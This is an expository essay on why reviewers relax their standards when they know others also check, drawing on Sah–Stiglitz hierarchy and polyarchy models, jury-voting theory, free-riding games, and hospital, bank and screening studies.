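# Why reviewers lower their standards when they know that others also review

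## How the arrangement of reviewers turns individual errors into collective ones

On a children's ward in an English hospital, two nurses usually have to sign for a medicine before a child receives it. The second nurse is supposed to check the preparation against the prescription independently, so that a slip by the first does not reach the child. In practice, the check is looser. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) quotes a nurse describing how a colleague holds up the bottle and names the drug and the dose, "and the other person just says, yes or no," before both sign.

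Double review of this sort is very common. Banks call it the four-eyes principle, and journals send papers to two referees. The reasoning is that two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one is to make it alone. But the two reviewers usually know about each other. A reviewer here means a person, an office or an AI system that approves or rejects an item. A reviewer who knows that someone else also checks may approve more readily, look less carefully, or go along with a verdict the other has already given. When does this happen, and how much does it reduce the value of the second review?

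As a baseline, we need to know how much a second review helps when nobody changes their behaviour. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out in the 1980s.

### The model with fixed error rates

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, imagine an organisation that must choose among many projects, some good and some bad. A reviewer approves a good project with chance p1 and a bad one with chance p2. Reviewers are fallible, so p1 is below 1 and p2 is above 0, but they are better than a coin toss, so p1 is larger than p2. The chance of a false rejection (refusing a good project) is 1 − p1, and the chance of a false approval (passing a bad one) is p2. Reviewers tell each other only their verdicts, not the evidence behind them, since nobody can fully pass on everything they know.

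There are two basic ways to arrange a pair of reviewers. In a hierarchy, an item passes only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, it passes if either does. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare these arrangements to components wired in series and in parallel.

Each reviewer has a chance p of approving a given item. In a hierarchy, the item must get past the first reviewer (chance p) and then the second (chance p again), so it passes with chance p². In a polyarchy, it fails only if both reviewers refuse it, which happens with chance (1 − p)², so it passes with chance 1 − (1 − p)².

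Suppose each reviewer approves a good item with probability p1 = 0.8 and a bad one with probability p2 = 0.3. A hierarchy of two, where both must approve, passes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good items and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. A polyarchy of two, where one approval is enough, passes 1 − 0.2² = 96% of good items and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of bad ones. Compared with a lone reviewer, the hierarchy cuts false approvals from 30% to 9% but raises false rejections from 20% to 36%. The polyarchy cuts false rejections to 4% but raises false approvals to 51%.

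Breast screening with two readers is a real example of a polyarchy, if recalling a woman for further tests counts as approval and the women who should be approved are those with cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening examinations in which two radiologists read the images without seeing each other's verdicts. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women and the second added 612. Cancers found and false alarms both increased, as the formula predicts, with cancers rising from 616 to 698 and false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842.

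Which arrangement is better depends on how many items are bad and how much harm a bad one does. Sah and Stiglitz compare the arrangements by supposing that both reviewers judge every item. The arrangement matters only when the reviewers disagree, because a polyarchy accepts those items and a hierarchy refuses them. The reviewers disagree on a good item with chance 2p1(1 − p1), here 32%, and on a bad item with chance 2p2(1 − p2), here 42%. Suppose there are 100 items, half of them good, and that accepting a good item gains one unit and accepting a bad one loses one. The reviewers then disagree on 16 good items and 21 bad ones, so the organisation should refuse the items they disagree on. The hierarchy gains 27.5 units, a lone reviewer 25, and the polyarchy 22.5. If more than about 57% of the items were good, the polyarchy would beat the hierarchy.

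The polyarchy does worse here than the lone reviewer, so adding a second reviewer can do harm even when both work exactly as they would alone.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of n members in which an item passes if at least k approve. If each member approves independently with chance p, the item's chance of passing is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from n members. Setting k = n gives the hierarchy's rule, and k = 1 gives the polyarchy's. However, every committee member reviews every item, while the second reviewer in a hierarchy sees only what the first approved. The forms can also be combined. If an item goes to m separate hierarchies of n reviewers and needs approval from only one hierarchy, it passes with chance 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

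| Arrangement | Good items passed | Bad items passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |
| Committee of three, two approvals needed | 90% | 22% |
| Polyarchy of two hierarchies, two reviewers in each | 87% | 17% |

The last two arrangements make fewer errors of both kinds than a lone reviewer does. Sah and Stiglitz show that stacking such arrangements can bring both error rates as close to zero as one likes, however fallible the individual reviewers, and that the only limit is the cost of all those reviewers. Most rules that add another signature probably rest on a similar expectation.

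### Two assumptions behind the arithmetic

The promise depends on reviewers making their errors independently. In a footnote to *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the 1985 version of their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz assume that judgments are independent across reviewers and projects. This assumption justifies multiplying p by p, but it fails if both reviewers rely on the same misleading document, because one reviewer's mistake about a bad item then makes the other's more likely. With a correlation of one half between their verdicts on bad items, the hierarchy in the example passes 19.5% of them instead of 9%. If the two always err together, it passes 30%, the same as one reviewer. Errors can be correlated in this way even when both reviewers are careful and neither knows of the other.

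The promise also depends on each reviewer behaving the same whether or not others review. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) first take error rates as given and equal in both arrangements. They drop this assumption later in the paper, because a reviewer who knows about a second review has reason to choose a different cut-off, the observed quality above which the reviewer approves.

In 1988 Sah and Stiglitz looked for conditions under which a reviewer's error rates could be treated as fixed. Suppose each reviewer receives only a yes-or-no signal of whether an item is good, and the signal is right more than half the time, both for good items and for bad ones. Then voting with the signal serves the organisation better than voting against it, whatever the others do, and error rates stay the same in committees of any size. The reviewers in the worked example meet these conditions. The result is correct,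 but it compares only those two ways of voting. It leaves out approving everything regardless of the signal, on the ground that an organisation would do better to shrink the committee than to keep such a member. However, the organisation can remove that member only if it knows who it is. The model also assumes that every reviewer shares the organisation's goals, and Sah and Stiglitz say that they ignore incentives, so no reviewer in the model saves effort at the organisation's expense.

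The omitted option is rubber-stamping, which means giving an approval that does not depend on the item's quality. If the second reviewer in the hierarchy rubber-stamps, the pair passes 80% of good items and 30% of bad ones, the same as the first reviewer would alone, but the organisation pays two salaries. If each relies on the other and both rubber-stamp, everything passes, and the organisation would have been better off with one reviewer who believed that nobody else was checking.

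### Three forms of slackening

Slackening here means approving more readily, examining less, or deferring to another verdict because others also review. Each of these behaviours affects p1 and p2 differently.

A reviewer who lowers the cut-off still examines the item properly but demands less of it, so p1 and p2 both rise. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small-business clients. Under bank rules that the loan officers knew in advance, some of these ratings needed a credit officer's approval and others did not. Loan officers proposed significantly higher ratings when approval was required. They were just as likely to use their own discretion in these assessments, which suggests that they were still exercising judgment but being more generous.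 This is not a pure case of lowered standards, because the loan officers' pay or appraisal depended on lending volume and the credit officers' did not, which gave the two groups different interests in the rating.

A reviewer who spends less effort learns less about the item, and p1 and p2 move closer together. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a focus-group study in which nurses at an Australian children's hospital said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses involved. This suggests that they were more likely to skip the check when they trusted their colleagues. The evidence is self-reported, but people rarely invent admissions of this kind.

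A reviewer who defers may examine the item with full care and still vote with the earlier reviewer. The chance of approval then depends on the earlier verdict, so deference breaks independence as well as constancy. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* draws on a trial with 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader was more likely to recall her too if the first verdict was visible.

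### What the final record leaves out

Someone who has only the record of approvals will struggle to tell these three apart. If 1,000 items, half of them good, go through the hierarchy of the worked example, the first reviewer approves 400 good items and 150 bad ones and sends these 550 on. A second reviewer who works as if alone approves 365 of them. If the record shows that the second reviewer approved 495 instead, at least three explanations are consistent with that number.

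- The second reviewer read all 550 items carefully but set a lower cut-off. If the noise in the reviewer's reading of quality follows a bell curve, about 389 good items and 106 bad ones pass.
- The second reviewer read three items in ten at the usual standard and signed the rest unread. About 376 good items and 119 bad ones pass.
- The second reviewer read everything and privately wanted to refuse 185 items, but gave way to the first signature on 130 of them, without regard to how bad they looked. Again about 376 good items and 119 bad ones pass.

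The careless reader and the deferential one produce the same totals, so even an auditor who learned years later which items were bad could not tell the two readers apart by counting. The lower cut-off lets through 13 fewer bad items, but to notice the difference, an auditor would need to know the true quality of nearly everything that passed, and organisations seldom know that.

So the evidence has to come from outside the file. Researchers can hide the earlier verdict, as in the screening trial, or watch the checks take place. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they observed. Nurses checked independently for 36 of these, or 1.0%. For 92.5% they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information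 that may influence the other, as with the bottle of paracetamol. Only 6.5% of the doses had an incomplete check or none, so compliance looked excellent. Yet the researchers found no significant link between these mandated double-checks and fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is possible but the study gives no good evidence of one.

Observation does not always show why a nurse confirms a bottle. The nurse may be deferring to a colleague who has just announced the answer, or may be saving effort on a familiar drug. One nurse whom Sutherland and colleagues observed gave the second reason for not repeating the whole process at every dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today."

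### Bribery, incompetence and overload

Slackening is the part of a reviewer's lapse that would disappear if the reviewer worked alone. Other problems can also make a second signature worthless, but they would remain without other reviewers, and they need different remedies. A bribed reviewer passes the bad item whether or not anyone else looks at it. An incompetent reviewer has p1 and p2 close together in every arrangement, and the fixed-error formulas already cover that case because the reviewer's behaviour doesn't change. An overloaded reviewer skips checks for lack of time and would skip them when working alone too.

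By this test, the Swiss loan officers did lower their standards. They had an interest in lending more to every client, but they inflated ratings more when somebody else had to approve the ratings.

On hospital wards, overload occurs alongside the tendency to check less carefully when a colleague also checks. Sutherland and colleagues attribute primed checks partly to a lack of staff and time, and in a British survey that Zhao and colleagues include, 40 of 48 nurses named staff shortages and high workload as barriers to double-checking. The second check adds to that workload, taking 6.4 minutes on average in Westbrook and colleagues' study, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Requiring a second reviewer can therefore lower the quality of checking by using up time, even if no nurse relies on another. More staff would ease the time pressure but wouldn't stop a nurse with plenty of time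 from saying yes because a colleague has already looked.

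## When a lower standard is the right response to a second review

A reviewer who lowers their standard because somebody else will also check the item may be doing what the organisation needs. In a hierarchy, each extra reviewer adds another chance of rejecting a good item. Two reviewers who each apply the standard that would suit them alone can therefore be too strict together, and they may do better if both relax. Whether a lower standard is a lapse depends on what the other reviewer does.

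### Choosing a cut-off

Later in their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose p1 and p2 instead of treating them as fixed. An item has a true value x, but the reviewer observes y = x + θ, where θ is a random error, and approves the item if y is above a cut-off R. If L is the cumulative distribution of the error, the reviewer approves an item of value x with probability 1 − L(R − x). Lowering R raises this probability for good and bad items alike, so the reviewer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

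The reviewers do not see each other's observations, but they know how the organisation has arranged the reviews. The second reviewer in a hierarchy knows that every item has already passed once, so the pile is better than the original one. The first reviewer faces the original pile but knows that approval only sends an item on to another check.

The first and second reviewers' positions are equivalent. The hierarchy's expected profit is the average of x · p(x, R1) · p(x, R2), where p(x, R) is the chance of getting past a reviewer with cut-off R. Swapping R1 and R2 leaves that average unchanged. So if only one pair of cut-offs is best, the two cut-offs must be equal, and the first reviewer has as much reason to lower the standard as the second.

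In a polyarchy, reviewers have reason to raise their standards, because somebody else may already have refused the item and nobody will correct a false approval. Sah and Stiglitz find that reviewers in a polyarchy should be more conservative than reviewers in a hierarchy when there are two types of item with equal gains and losses, and errors are spread evenly over a range.

### A worked example

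Suppose a good item is worth +1, a bad item is worth −1, and 40% of items are good. A reviewer observes an item's worth plus an error that is equally likely to take any value from −2 to +2. A good item can then look like anything from −1 to +3, and a bad item like anything from −3 to +1. An observation above +1 can only come from a good item, and one below −1 only from a bad item. An observation between −1 and +1 doesn't help the reviewer tell which kind the item is, because good and bad items are equally likely to produce it. Half the good items and half the bad ones fall in this range.

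Choosing a cut-off therefore means choosing whether to refuse all doubtful items (+1) or approve them all (−1). A lone reviewer sees 20 items that are clearly good, 30 that are clearly bad and 50 doubtful ones, of which 20 are good and 30 bad. Approving the doubtful items would gain 20 and lose 30, so the reviewer should use +1, which gives a payoff of 0.20 per item.

With a second reviewer in series, an item must pass both reviews. If both reviewers keep the cut-off at +1, a good item has to look clearly good to each of them, and only 10 of the 40 pass. The payoff falls to 0.10, half the payoff with one reviewer. If both lower the cut-off to −1, all 40 good items pass. A bad item passes only if it looks doubtful to both reviewers, which happens to 15 of the 60, and the payoff rises to 0.25.

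| Arrangement | Cut-offs | Good items passed (of 40) | Bad items passed (of 60) | Payoff per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | +1 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One reviewer | −1 | 40 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Hierarchy of two | +1 and +1 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hierarchy of two | −1 and −1 | 40 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Hierarchy, second reviewer signs everything | −1 and none | 40 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Polyarchy of two | +1 and +1 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
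| Polyarchy of two | −1 and −1 | 40 | 45 | −0.05 |

The first reviewer applies the same lower standard in both hierarchies, but the payoff is 0.25 when the second reviewer actually reviews and 0.10 when the second reviewer approves everything. The lower standard is the best available choice if the second review is real, but otherwise it yields half of what a lone reviewer would earn.

The polyarchy also does better than the hierarchy here, even though most items are bad. When every reviewer approved a fixed 80% of good items and 30% of bad ones, the hierarchy did better unless good items were fairly common. When reviewers can choose their cut-offs, they become stricter if good items are scarce, and a polyarchy of strict reviewers loses fewer good items than a hierarchy does. Sah and Stiglitz find that, in this model, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half of the items are good.

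### The selection externality

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy are two separate firms, and each keeps the profit from the projects it accepts. A project goes to one firm at random and moves to the other only if the first refuses it. Neither firm can tell whether the other has already refused a project.

This creates what Sah and Stiglitz call a selection externality: each firm's choice of cut-off affects the total in a way the firm has no reason to consider. When a firm accepts a good project that its rival would have accepted anyway, the firm gains the whole profit, but the economy gains nothing. A firm's expected profit is half the average of x · p(2 − p′), where p and p′ are the chances that the firm and its rival would accept the project. The factor 2 − p′ is the sum of 1, for projects that reach the firm first, and 1 − p′, for those that the rival has refused. A planner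 choosing the firm's cut-off would count only the 1 − p′, because the firm's approval changes the total only when the rival refuses.

When 40 of 100 items are good, no harm results because both firms use +1, as a planner would tell them to. When 65 are good, each firm does best for itself at −1. Together they then earn 38.8 units per 100 items, compared with 48.8 if both used +1 and 47.5 for a single firm with no rival. Adding a second firm therefore reduces the total, even though neither firm is careless or has misjudged the other.

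This problem doesn't arise in a hierarchy, because both reviewers maximise the organisation's profit. The cut-off that is best for one reviewer, given the other's cut-off, is therefore also best for the organisation. This assumes that reviewers care only about that profit and that reviewing takes them no effort. If careful review does take effort, a reviewer has a personal reason to review less carefully.

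### Whether people adjust in the predicted direction

In *Context and Aggregation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021) tested these predictions in a Danish laboratory with 176 participants. Each participant judged pictures of a red circle on a line. The circle's size and position determined the picture's value through a formula that participants had to learn from feedback. They trained alone on 100 pictures and then judged 200 more, either alone or with the same anonymous partner throughout, in a hierarchy or a polyarchy. The analysis uses the last 50 pictures, when learning had mostly levelled off.

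Participants in hierarchies lowered their cut-offs compared with those who worked alone. The estimated shift was almost the same for the first and second reviewers, as the symmetry argument predicts, though the evidence for each is modest, with one-sided p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. The shift was too small to offset the effect of needing two approvals. Half of the pictures were good, but hierarchies accepted 37% of all pictures and lone reviewers 47%. Accuracy was about 82% in hierarchies and 87% for lone reviewers, so the second reviewer made decisions worse in this task. Members of hierarchies relaxed their cut-offs too little, and they also became worse at telling good pictures from bad ones, which the 1984 model doesn't include. Christensen and colleagues attribute the drop in discrimination mainly to poorer feedback, since the first reviewer often can't tell whose judgment produced the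 result and the second sees only what the first has passed, but they can't exclude reduced effort.

Participants in polyarchies should have become stricter, but they did not, whether the pair shared the payoff or each member kept their own. When one member of a polyarchy always went first, that member's estimated cut-off even fell. Christensen and colleagues suggest that people in a hierarchy notice their dependence on each other because every acceptance takes two approvals, while in a polyarchy either member can accept alone. This is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about why participants lowered their cut-offs in a hierarchy. They would do so if they reasoned strategically, but also if they simply relaxed whenever somebody else was checking. The two explanations predict different behavior in a polyarchy, and participants there showed no sign of strategic reasoning.

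### Counting only the cases where the verdict matters

A reviewer can find the right cut-off without Sah and Stiglitz's equations by asking when the verdict changes the outcome. Under a unanimity rule, a reviewer's verdict does so only if all the others approve, since otherwise the item fails anyway. The reviewer should therefore decide as if the others had approved, and treat their approval as evidence about the item.

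Let q1 and q2 be the chances that all the other reviewers approve a good item and a bad one. If errors are independent, a reviewer under unanimity should approve when

(odds that the item is good, on the reviewer's own evidence) × (q1 ÷ q2) × (gain from a good item ÷ loss from a bad one) > 1.

In the worked example, the odds that a doubtful item is good are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the gain equals the loss. A second reviewer with a cut-off of −1 passes every good item and half the bad ones, so q1 ÷ q2 is 2. Multiplying this by the odds gives 1.33, which is above 1, so the first reviewer should approve the item. If the second reviewer approves everything, q1 ÷ q2 is 1 and the product is 0.67, so the first reviewer should refuse it.

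Political scientists developed this reasoning for juries. Under the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member if the members are better than chance and judge independently. Theorists usually proved this by assuming that each member votes "sincerely", as if deciding alone. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks showed that it is often irrational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all members want the same outcome.

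*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies the point to juries that convict only if everyone votes to convict, so conviction corresponds to approval. Take a jury of three in which guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each juror has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Suppose one juror's signal points to innocence and the other two vote by their signals. The first juror's vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict, which means two signals point to guilt and one to innocence. The defendant is then 70% likely to be guilty, so the juror should vote to convict despite the private signal.

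But if every juror always reasoned this way and convicted regardless, the others' votes would carry no information and the argument would collapse. In equilibrium, a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict with some probability s, just high enough to make the two votes equally attractive. For a jury of n, this requires

((0.7 + 0.3s) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7s))ⁿ⁻¹ = 7/3.

The solution is s = 0.31 for three jurors and 0.65 for six. The six-person jury convicts an innocent defendant 19% of the time, compared with 14% for the three-person jury, even though it needs twice as many votes. Both juries acquit about half of guilty defendants. Adding reviewers under a unanimity rule can therefore increase false approvals, whereas it would reduce them if each reviewer's error rate stayed fixed.

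The jurors are right to lower their standard. The unanimity rule makes verdicts less accurate, and voting against their signals recovers part of the loss. If all six voted by their signals, they would almost never convict an innocent defendant, but they would acquit 88% of the guilty and reach the right verdict only 56% of the time. With the lower standard, they are right 66% of the time. Even so, one juror alone would be right 70% of the time, and three jurors deciding by majority would be right 78% of the time.

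Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction in the laboratory. Participants in groups of three or six each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, then voted under either majority rule or unanimity. Some groups deliberated first. Under unanimity without deliberation, participants whose signal pointed to "innocence" voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. Such votes were much less common under majority rule, so participants were responding to the voting rule and not just making mistakes.

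The group results fit the theory less well. If everyone with a guilty signal votes to convict, the observed rates imply that groups of three convict the innocent about 17% of the time and groups of six about 7%. The larger group does better because its members, like the people in the Danish experiment, relaxed their standards by less than the theory predicts.

Jurors in these models vote at the same time, but reviewers in a hierarchy act in turn. In theory this makes no difference, because both decide on the same information. A second reviewer knows that the first approved, and a juror who reasons pivotally supposes that the others did. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* credits Dekel and Piccione (2000) with proving that the predictions carry over to voting in sequence. In its own experiments, however, participants voted significantly differently in sequence than simultaneously. Seeing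 an earlier verdict seems to influence people in ways that imagining one does not.

### Where the argument stops

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, gives a reason not to worry too much when rational reviewers depart from their own evidence. Suppose all the reviewers share the same goal and use the combination of voting rules that serves it best. No reviewer can gain by changing their own rule alone, because any gain for one would be a gain for all, and the combination would not have been the best. The best combination is therefore an equilibrium, and if sincere voting works well, some equilibrium works at least as well. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, use this result for juries whose members' information may be correlated in any way.

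The argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but reviewers may still end up in a bad one. If both reviewers in a hierarchy refuse everything, neither can improve matters alone, because the other will still reject every case. If both approve everything, and each knows this about the other, then each knows that their own verdict decides every case. Each therefore has good reason to start reading if reading takes no effort. Mutual rubber-stamping must then have some further cause, such as a mistaken belief about the other reviewer or the effort of reading.

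The best joint rule can also set different standards for different reviewers. Suppose that only 20 items in 100 are good in the worked example. Sah and Stiglitz's solution gives both reviewers the same cut-off, one third, and earns 0.067 per item. The pair earns 0.10 if one reviewer uses a cut-off of +1 and the other −1. But the strict reviewer passes only items that are certainly good, so the lenient one never refuses any of them, and the strict reviewer would earn the same 0.10 alone. Similarly, the jury of three can be right at most 70% of the time, and it can reach this if one juror follows the signal and two always vote to convict. In both cases it is efficient for some reviewers to rubber-stamp, but it would be more efficient not to hire them.

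Sah and Stiglitz (1988) found that reviewers should not adjust at all if they have only a yes-or-no signal that is usually right. Pivotal reasoning explains why. Let p1 and p2 be the chances of a yes signal for a good item and a bad item. Voting with the signal instead of against it raises the reviewer's chance of approving a good item by 2p1 − 1 and lowers the chance of approving a bad one by 1 − 2p2. Both changes help whenever the reviewer's vote decides the outcome, and the other reviewers' behaviour affects only how often that happens.

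Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors also have yes-or-no signals, but they do adjust, because they can convict regardless of the signal, an option that Sah and Stiglitz left out. Whether a reviewer should ignore the signal depends on how many others have to approve. Suppose half of the items are good, and reviewers who follow their signals approve 80% of good items and 30% of bad ones. After a "no" signal, the odds that the item is good are 0.2 to 0.7, or 0.29. In a hierarchy of two, the other reviewer's approval multiplies these odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, to 0.76, so the reviewer should still refuse. In a hierarchy of three, two other approvals raise the odds to 2.03, so the reviewer should approve despite the signal.

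The rule for handling disagreement also matters. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit sets the defendant free. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials or communication among jurors to the model, and identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity outperforms every other rule. With mistrials, a lone dissenter can only send the case to another jury, so dissent has less serious consequences and jurors have less reason to suppress it. An organisation that sends split verdicts to a third reviewer probably gets a similar benefit. Communication is less certain to help, because the voting rule also affects how much people talk. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports Feddersen's view that unanimity seems to promote discussion less than some people have thought.

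### A test for harmful slackening

In all the models, the right standard depends on how good the other review is, which the reviewer usually can't see. So a lower standard is efficient rather than harmful only if the later review is as strong as the earlier reviewer assumes.

The strength of the second review is the ratio q1 ÷ q2, or how much more often the later reviewer approves good items than bad ones. In the worked example, with 40 good items in 100, the first reviewer should lower the cut-off only if this ratio is above 1.5. Suppose the second reviewer signs a share of the items unread and judges the rest at −1. The pair earns 0.25 minus 0.15 times that share if the first reviewer lowers the cut-off, and 0.20 whatever the share if the first reviewer keeps it at +1. The lower standard is right as long as the second reviewer signs fewer than a third of the items unread, and harmful beyond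 that.

The ratio has to be measured on the items that the first reviewer passes. Suppose both reviewers in the example rely on the same document and so make the same error on every item. Working alone with a cut-off of −1, the second reviewer refuses half of all bad items and looks competent. But the first reviewer has already refused those same items, so the second reviewer approves everything that the first one passes and does nothing to correct the first reviewer's lower standard.

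An organisation can measure how many bad items the second reviewer catches by slipping known ones in among those the first reviewer has approved. It needs to repeat the check from time to time, because the first reviewer's assumption about the second may be out of date. In the Danish experiment, participants had learned the task alone, and anyone who expected a partner to judge as sharply as a lone reviewer would have overestimated the partner.

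Hospital policy required the nurses whom Westbrook and colleagues observed to get an independent second check. A nurse who assumed the check would be independent might reasonably prepare a dose with slightly less care, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse had already heard information that could influence the result, so the second nurse could easily repeat the first nurse's error.

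## Free-riding when careful review is costly

Careful reading takes time and attention, which the models in the last section leave out. The reviewer alone puts in this effort, but finding a flaw benefits everyone it would have harmed. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they expect people to supply too little of it when each person must put in the effort alone. Free-riding means saving one's own effort because others' effort brings the same benefit. A reviewer who free-rides usually signs an item without reading it.

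Reviewers can free-ride even when they all want the same outcome and know exactly how often the others read.

### A game with costly examination

Suppose that n reviewers must all sign an item before it passes. Each reviewer either examines the item or signs it without examining it, not knowing what the others have chosen. Examining costs the reviewer c and catches a flaw with probability d. Signing without examining costs nothing and catches nothing. Let B be each reviewer's expected loss on an item that nobody examines, which is the probability that the item has a flaw multiplied by the reviewer's own loss if the flaw gets through.

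A lone reviewer gains Bd by examining, and should do so if Bd is more than c. When there are other reviewers, an examination makes a difference only if all of them miss the flaw. If each examines with chance s, each catches the flaw with chance sd, and all n − 1 of them miss it with chance (1 − sd)ⁿ⁻¹. When reviewers all behave alike and sometimes sign unread, examining and signing must be equally attractive, so

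B d (1 − s d)ⁿ⁻¹ = c.

Let d be 0.9 and let Bd be 10c, so that examining is worth ten times its cost to a lone reviewer. The equation then holds when the other reviewers together miss a flaw one time in ten. This happens if a single colleague always examines, or if several colleagues each examine less often.

| Reviewers | Chance that each examines | Chance that nobody examines | Chance that a flaw passes |
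|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 | 76% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 49% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 5.6% | 7.7% |

Adding a second reviewer cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%, but each reviewer after that raises it. A group of ten does more work than a pair, with an average of 2.5 reviewers examining each item instead of two. But the ten don't know who else is examining an item, so sometimes five of them examine it and sometimes none do.

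As the group grows, the chance that a flaw passes approaches c ÷ Bd, which is 10% here. A lone reviewer also passes 10% of flaws, but the rates match only because of the numbers chosen. If examining were worth five times its cost instead of ten, two reviewers would pass 4% of flaws, three 8.9% and four 11.7%, which is more than a lone reviewer would pass.

In any group of two or more, each reviewer's expected total of effort and losses from flaws is c ÷ d, or 1.11c. As the group grows, each reviewer saves just enough effort to offset the losses from the extra flaws, so the reviewers are no worse off. The extra flaws do hurt people who depend on the check without taking part in it, such as patients or customers.

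The effort of careful review doesn't explain why everyone would rubber-stamp, though. In this game, everyone does so only if examining takes more effort than it would be worth to a lone reviewer, and here it is worth ten times the effort.

### Naming who examines

The same ten reviewers can do much better if everyone knows which two will examine the items. Suppose Ana and Ben examine every item and the other eight sign without examining. A third examination would help only if Ana and Ben both missed a flaw, which happens 1% of the time. It would be worth 0.1c, less than the effort c it takes, so the other eight are right to sign. Ana's examination matters when Ben misses a flaw, which happens 10% of the time, so it is worth exactly the effort it takes. With slightly higher stakes, she would strictly prefer to examine. The same is true for Ben. No reviewer gains by changing behaviour alone,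 so this is also an equilibrium, and the chance that a flaw passes stays at 1% however many others sign.

Naming two examiners doesn't require anyone to act against their own interest. A rule that all ten reviewers must read carefully is much harder to sustain. If nine colleagues did examine the item, a tenth examination would be worth almost nothing, so each reviewer would have a reason to break the rule.

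Naming Ana and Ben divides the cost unfairly. Their expected cost is 1.11c each per item, while the other eight have an expected cost of 0.11c each, so everyone would prefer somebody else to be named. Rotation would solve this. If each of the ten takes a turn on one item in five, each person's average cost is 0.31c per item, compared with 1.11c when everyone decides independently.

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, prove a general version of this result for committees whose members can each gather one piece of evidence at a personal cost. There is a largest committee size at which every member is willing to gather evidence. Any larger committee has an equilibrium in which that many members gather evidence and the rest never do. There are also equilibria in which some members always gather evidence and others decide at random whether to do so.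 For a given number who always gather evidence, each additional member who decides at random makes the group worse off.

Even the named examiners do less than the group would want. In the example, a third examination would save each of the ten reviewers 0.1c, or c in total, which just equals the effort it takes. If the flaw would harm twenty people equally, a third examination would save 2c for the same effort, but no reviewer would volunteer. Koriyama and Szentes find the same shortfall in every equilibrium of their model, because members weigh only their own benefit.

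### Changing the assumptions

The game assumes no false alarms. If examiners sometimes object to good items, each extra examiner also blocks some of those, and the best number of examiners may be lower. The game also gives all reviewers equal stakes. A reviewer with twenty times as much to lose would examine even if two others already had, and the others, expecting this, would have less reason to examine. The game also omits the sense of personal responsibility and the way pay sets the size of B.

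The assumption that examining is all or nothing also matters. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) studies a team guarding a system against errors, in which each member chooses how thoroughly to check and all are punished if an error gets through. Adding members always makes each one less careful, but the team may become more or less reliable, depending on how steeply the cost of care rises as a member's miss rate falls.

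Suppose the extra effort needed to reduce a member's miss rate slightly further is proportional to that miss rate raised to the power −e. An error then gets past all n members with probability aⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁺ᵉ⁾, where a measures how burdensome care is relative to the punishment. The signing game is the case where e is 0 and a is 0.1. Cheng's condition for extra members to help is that e is greater than 1. If e is 2, halving the miss rate makes any further improvement take four times as much effort. With a still at 0.1, one member lets through 32% of errors, two let through 22%, three 18% and ten 12%. The members relax only a little when others join, because a small relaxation already saves them a lot of effort. But the share of errors that get through never falls below 10%, however many join.

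So extra reviewers are more likely to help when a check can be more or less thorough and the last bit of care takes a lot of effort. They are less likely to help when each reviewer is mainly deciding whether to open the file.

### Jury size

Juries raise the same problem, but a juror's evidence can wrongly suggest either guilt or innocence. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, assumes identical jurors who want a correct verdict and initially think guilt and innocence equally likely. Each juror can make a fixed effort to follow the trial and receive a signal that is correct with probability q. The majority of signals decides the verdict. Mukhopadhaya finds that when all jurors are equally likely to make this effort, a larger jury can reach the correct verdict less often, and uses this result to dispute American judges' view that six-person juries are inferior to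 twelve-person ones.

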